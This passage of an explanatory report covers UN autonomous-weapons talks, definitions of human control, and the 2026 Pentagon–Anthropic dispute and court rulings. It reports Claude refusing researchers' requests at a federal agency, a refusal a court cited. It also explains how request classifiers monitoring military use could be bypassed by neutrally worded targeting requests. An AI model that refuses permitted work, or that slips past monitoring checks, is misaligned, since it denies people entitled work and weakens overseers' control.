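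Those majorities were not enough under the consensus rule. Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference ended early on November 21 without accepting the proposal. Its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

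Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". With milder wording, governments can work on a text before deciding whether it will bind them. The experts may recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but one objection could still block it.

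Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. States now have a shared definition and a deadline for writing an instrument, but the outcome doesn't require any country to change its weapons.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would not need Russia's consent, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the mine ban.

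### Where governments and campaigners stand

Governments described their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The table combines those statements with others that governments and organisations made before and after the November conference.

| | New binding rules | Which weapons, and how much control |
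|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed; wants more expert work and voluntary exchanges about national practice | Accepts "control and human judgment" as a means of following existing law |
| Russia | Sees no convincing reason for new limits or bans | Considers human control important, but wants each state to decide its form |
| China | Supports developing rules by consensus within the convention | Its 2018 criteria describe only extreme systems |
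| France | Would accept negotiations, or another mandate that everyone supports | Wants bans on some weapons and regulation of others |
| Red Cross | Wants a treaty urgently | Would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest |
| Stop Killer Robots | Wants a treaty urgently | Would ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest |

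Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to prevent. Russia is right that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But if each state chooses its own form of control, one government can insist on approving every target while another counts switching the weapon on as sufficient control.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report from June, says British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Jamming strengthens the case for dropping it, since a human can't choose a target for a drone that has lost its link. The case is weaker for targets that a crew can mark before the link fails, because last-mile software can already complete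 those attacks.

Dropping the requirement that people always choose the target would be a large change, because it rules out autonomous weapons as they are normally defined. The report describes only a debate among officials.

### Nuclear weapons and the Trump–Xi talks

Governments have found it easier to promise human control of nuclear weapons, which few armed forces want software to control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Russia was not part of either pledge. Neither pledge is a treaty or provides for inspections.

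The three-country pledge covers more of the kill chain, because software can influence a nuclear decision by supplying the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, people would still have made the final decision, but they would have based it on false information from a computer.

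The United States included similar wording on nuclear control in its February 2023 declaration on military AI, which it invited other countries to join. It removed that wording from the version it published that November.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

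Without a written text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means choosing each target, approving a list of targets or starting the machine. China's phrase does appear in writing, but it concerns AI in general and does not mention weapons.

### Approving every recommendation unread

Software might propose targets to an officer who approves each one without looking. If the approval goes to a gun crew, the software is decision support, which neither the directive nor the UN definition covers. If the approval launches a missile directly, the system is probably semi-autonomous in American terms, because an operator has formally selected the target. The directive still requires appropriate human judgment, which this officer is not exercising. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so a manufacturer could avoid much of the scrutiny by adding an approval button.

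The UN wording lists three tasks, identifying, selecting and engaging, so a government could argue that a token human contribution to any one of them takes a weapon out of the definition. Shortly before the final session, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, proposed a change in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). He wanted the group to drop "identify" and treat identifying as part of selecting, so that a token human step would not be enough to exclude a weapon. The final text kept all three verbs.

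The attack could still be illegal. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the law permits attacks on that kind of target, and confirming that the particular object is of that kind. An officer who approves an attack without reading anything has done none of these. Armed forces usually check a planned target in several stages, so colleagues may have done them earlier, but then the officer's final approval adds no protection beyond their checks.

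The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. It did not cover systems in which software makes a recommendation and a person approves it, where the bias is at least as likely.

An officer who approves every recommendation the software makes may still be checking them, because they might all be good. An army could test this in training by adding 50 obvious mistakes to the list. Approving all 50 would show that the officer was approving recommendations without checking them.

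### Choosing the area while software chooses the object

An officer might instead study an area carefully, set a time limit and launch a drone that picks its own target there. This drone counts as an autonomous weapon and the system with unread approvals does not, even though more human thought may go into the drone attack. The December draft stated that a weapon counts even if a person sets the parameters of its targets.

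Israel's Harpy, already in service, is an example. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a match. The Harpy breaks off the attack if the radar switches off. It finds the individual radar itself, after people have decided that such radars are lawful targets.

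The American rules are less clear when the area is small, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets. The propane tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia might count as such a group.

Lawyers disagree about when the officer must do the checking. The Red Cross holds that machines cannot make the legal judgment and that the attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. Sari replies that nobody can confirm what an object is before the weapon has found it, since the sensor could detect a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van. He argues that if a person had to complete every check before launch, no autonomous weapon could be legal, a conclusion the Red Cross itself does not accept.

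His objection is strong for a busy road but weaker for a patch of open sea that holds only enemy warships, where an officer could reasonably judge every possible target in advance. This is why the Red Cross wants strict limits on place, time and target type.

Sari sees three ways to handle the checks that remain after launch. The weapon can refer the decision to a person, which takes time and needs a working radio link. It can make the judgment itself, although current systems cannot weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be at risk, which is technically easiest but would make the weapon useless in many places.

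Limits on area and time also leave fewer chances for mistakes. Suppose a group of drones sees two new civilian lorries per square kilometre each hour and mistakes 1% of them for military lorries. Searching one square kilometre for an hour would produce an average of 0.02 false matches. Using the same software to search 100 square kilometres for six hours would produce an average of 12.

Investigators can also check such limits more easily than they can check whether an officer was paying attention. A drone that searches within a boundary has to store it, so investigators might recover the boundary from the wreckage. They would need the army's own records to find out whether anyone had read a recommendation before approving it.

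## The dispute over AI models in data centres directing weapons

The standard definitions of an autonomous weapon don't depend on where its software runs. In February 2026, however, OpenAI's central argument for supplying AI to the American armed forces was that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon because they would stay in data centres. The Pentagon had just broken with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which refused to lift its ban on using Claude for such weapons, and the Pentagon and Anthropic were soon in court.

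### How the talks with Anthropic failed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed the agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

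That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

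Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

### The cloud-only argument

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Its main argument about weapons has two premises and a conclusion:

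1. A fully autonomous weapon must run its AI model on board.
2. OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud.
3. OpenAI's models therefore cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is plausible because a drone that must keep choosing targets under heavy jamming needs its own model.

OpenAI also promised to run its own safety software, to provide engineers and safety researchers with security clearances, and to keep the right to end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. OpenAI describes these employees as "in the loop", but its announcement does not give them a say over individual strikes.

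OpenAI claimed that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's, and the court record partly supports this. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. A company that runs safety software on a cloud service can at least examine requests and block some of them.

### Choosing a target from a data centre

Suppose a drone sends its video to a data centre, where a large model selects a truck as the target and sends that selection back. The drone then attacks the truck without anyone's approval. Under the standard definition, the drone and the model together form an autonomous weapon, even though the model does not run on the drone.

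Anthropic also rejected the premise that such a weapon needs its model on board, according to a report in The Atlantic that Transformer quotes. The Atlantic called the distinction between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can belong to mesh networks, in which each machine relays signals for the others, and these networks can include data centres. Armed forces want drones that can survive a lost connection, but they want to keep the connection as long as possible because the most capable models are in the cloud.

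A cloud model might need only a brief connection to mark a target, in place of the pilot, for a drone with last-mile autonomy. If the model took five seconds to answer, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would move about 83 metres, but a small tracking program on the drone could keep the truck in view.

Jamming would make this system less reliable, but not unworkable. If 60 of 100 drones received a target before losing their links, those 60 could still attack. An army used to the low success rates of ordinary FPV drones might accept that.

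OpenAI's first premise is therefore true only of weapons that must choose targets without a connection. There is no public evidence that anyone has used an OpenAI model to choose targets over a connection, but running the model in the cloud does not prevent it.

### The steps before the strike

A cloud model can also carry out most of the steps before a strike without controlling the weapon. It could search satellite images, rank the vehicles it finds and assign a drone to each, leaving only the final approach to the drone's own computer. The Verge reported that the decisions leading up to a strike mostly involve powerful algorithms in the cloud, even if a local machine makes the final decision.

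If an officer properly reviews each target, this is decision support, which OpenAI's contract allows. If nobody does, the model is helping to direct an autonomous weapon. OpenAI promised that its technology would not *direct* such weapons. Even if sound, the cloud-only argument would show only that its models cannot *power* them, which supports only part of that promise.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

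Under this contract, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, but it has also released open-weight models, which the military can run on its own computers without OpenAI's classifiers. One of these was to translate commanders' orders in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg on February 12 that this use would have to comply with the company's usage policy, according to Sarah Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left in June 2025. The policy may bind the users legally, but OpenAI can't monitor a copy running on someone else's disconnected computer, which puts it in much the same position as Anthropic was with Claude.

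### What a classifier can check

A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, such as permitted and prohibited requests. OpenAI says running and updating classifiers will help it verify that the Pentagon respects the company's limits. A classifier could plausibly catch a request that openly tells a model to pick a target and fire.

A classifier would have more trouble with a request to rank 12 vehicles by the threat they pose, because the request could be worded identically whether the answer went to an officer's screen or straight to a drone. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm that a person had reviewed a decision before a strike. To check that, OpenAI would need records from the software officers use to approve targets, including how long each officer spent on the decision.

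The same source said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block anything the government considered legal. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, and the published parts of the contract don't show which account is correct. Full discretion would let OpenAI block some lawful uses, which is close to the power the Pentagon refused to let Anthropic have. Under the source's account, the classifiers would offer little protection against a legal use that crosses one of OpenAI's limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company does not "get to make operational decisions".

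### The wording of the weapons clause

The published contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", with some conditions. One is that the system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

This clause prohibits only what another rule already prohibits. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise without approving each target. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this is not a requirement for human control, in which case the clause might restrict very little. Even if it is one, the clause would add no limit beyond those in the directive.

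The word "independently" is also open to dispute. If an officer approved a list of targets without reading it, the Pentagon could say that the model had not acted independently.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the government could not weaken the limits by changing its rules. The published wording is less clear. A sentence about testing gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but the condition about human control has no date and could refer to whatever policy is in force at the time. This ambiguity became more important in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

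On March 2, OpenAI published additional wording on surveillance. The new text says that the Pentagon understands the contract to prohibit the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from companies. The announcement included no similar wording about weapons.

| Possible use | Does cloud-only supply prevent it? | Does the published clause prohibit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model on board a drone chooses targets | Yes, but not with open-weight models | Only where another rule requires human control |
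| A cloud model chooses targets and drones attack without approval | No, if the link lasts long enough | Only where another rule requires human control |
| A cloud model ranks targets and an officer decides | No | No |
| An open-weight model on military computers translates orders for drones | No | Probably not, since the contract is for cloud services |

### Judging a component apart from its weapon

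Shoker thinks arguments about the place of one model miss how these weapons work. She writes that OpenAI's usage policy allows two readings of the swarm contest. The translation model only turns speech into digital commands if people judge it by itself, but if they judge it as part of the kill chain, OpenAI is helping to build a weapon. She favours the second reading because people and machines share the decisions in such a system, and the trigger is the part with the least AI.

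She compares OpenAI's assurances with Google's defence of its work on Project Maven in 2018, when the company called its object-recognition software "non-offensive". The software did not fire weapons itself, but Maven later grew into the targeting system used against Iran. Google may have described the component accurately while giving the public little idea of what the whole system would do.

Shoker's argument needs a limit, because otherwise it would imply that a battery manufacturer participates in targeting. One possible test is whether a different output from the component would change what the weapon attacks. By that test, the translation model in the swarm contest would not be participating in targeting when it relayed an order to move, but it would be when its output determined what counted as a threat.

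She also argues that companies keep their military policies vague so that they can change them. OpenAI prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021, relaxed the ban in 2024 and accepted use for "all lawful purposes" in 2026. She does not see Anthropic as a hero, because its objection to autonomous weapons could disappear when its models improve.

Shoker understates the disagreement by describing Anthropic's demand as already the status quo in American policy. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews and tests, but Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of them altogether for now.

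### Anthropic's argument from reliability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them yet. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the weapons more reliable.

Anthropic told the court that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, according to a filing reposted by Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), a local blog. The lack of tests is a good reason not to guarantee that Claude would work, but it also left Anthropic with no measured failure rate to show the Pentagon. Anthropic's later robot tests give some support for caution, though they did not involve choosing targets.

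Measuring a model's reliability would take many tests. If it made no mistakes in 300 independent tests, the testers could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 1%. They would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%. The results would also apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and an enemy would try to create different ones.

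Transformer compares general-purpose models with the self-driving taxis of Waymo, which collected millions of miles of driving data, tested its cars extensively and still operates only in carefully mapped places. Developers have no comparable battlefield data for these models.

### The Pentagon's argument from command

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and military commanders, not suppliers, should decide how to use a weapon or program within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised such concerns and would never have "veto power" over the department.

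Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more concrete reason. He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack could hardly wait for an answer, but would need to call only if they wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, said under oath that the company had never wanted a role in approving operations and had offered contract wording that disclaimed any veto.

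Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that the state should control how military models are used. They point out that a supplier can restrict a government's choices, even without hostile intent, by training a model to refuse, updating it or withdrawing it. They propose making models replaceable and putting state-owned software between the model and any action.

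Their paper proposes a design but reports no experiments. The design offers a way to address the Pentagon's concern without unlimited use of any one model, and it would not let a model's output trigger an attack directly. If the US government adopted it, the government would be imposing on itself a limit much like the one it refused to accept from Anthropic.

### The August ruling in California

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

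Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms did not make Anthropic an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a fair chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

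Much of the evidence was about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Michael had written that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it could not access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Michael made a similar claim to his earlier one in a sworn statement, but a second statement he submitted a week later discussed only the risk from future updates. He had emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

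At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models were too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate properly, so it had to trust its supplier, Fortune (2026) reported. This argument also supports Anthropic's caution, because Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and opacity would be a problem with any company's model.

Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. She wrote that it remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. She objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice.

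### The September ruling in Washington

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one.

This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company might have good motives, but held that motives did not matter under the law.

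| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Upheld the designation |

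The judges could reach different results on the designations without contradicting each other, because the laws use different words. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile, since both cases arose from the same dispute.

They also gave different weight to Anthropic's control over Claude. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after installation. The appeals court found it enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This is technically reasonable, because a developer can train a model to refuse a task before delivering it and needs no access to it afterwards. But the Pentagon already tested each new version, and could look for such refusals before installing it.

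The evidence of actual refusals was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This apparently happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it.

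The court also cited a dispute over an overseas military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) links the operation to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. In the California case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both sides therefore doubted Claude's reliability in combat. The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse to help with an attack, while Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong thing.

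In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that contractors would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company's openly stated safety restrictions. The majority's broad reading of "manipulate" might also cover OpenAI, because it promises to train its models for safety and to run classifiers that affect what they do. The Pentagon would still have to find that these measures created a serious risk, which would be awkward because it had already agreed to them.

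### Since the rulings

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argued in its petition that the Pentagon had skipped the required notice, violated due process and retaliated against speech. Writing in Lawfare, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different purpose.

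*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not mean that Anthropic had won.

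For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business. On November 20 Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, but according to the court record, Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. RedState, which generally sympathised with the Pentagon, also reported that Anthropic had allowed weapons development.
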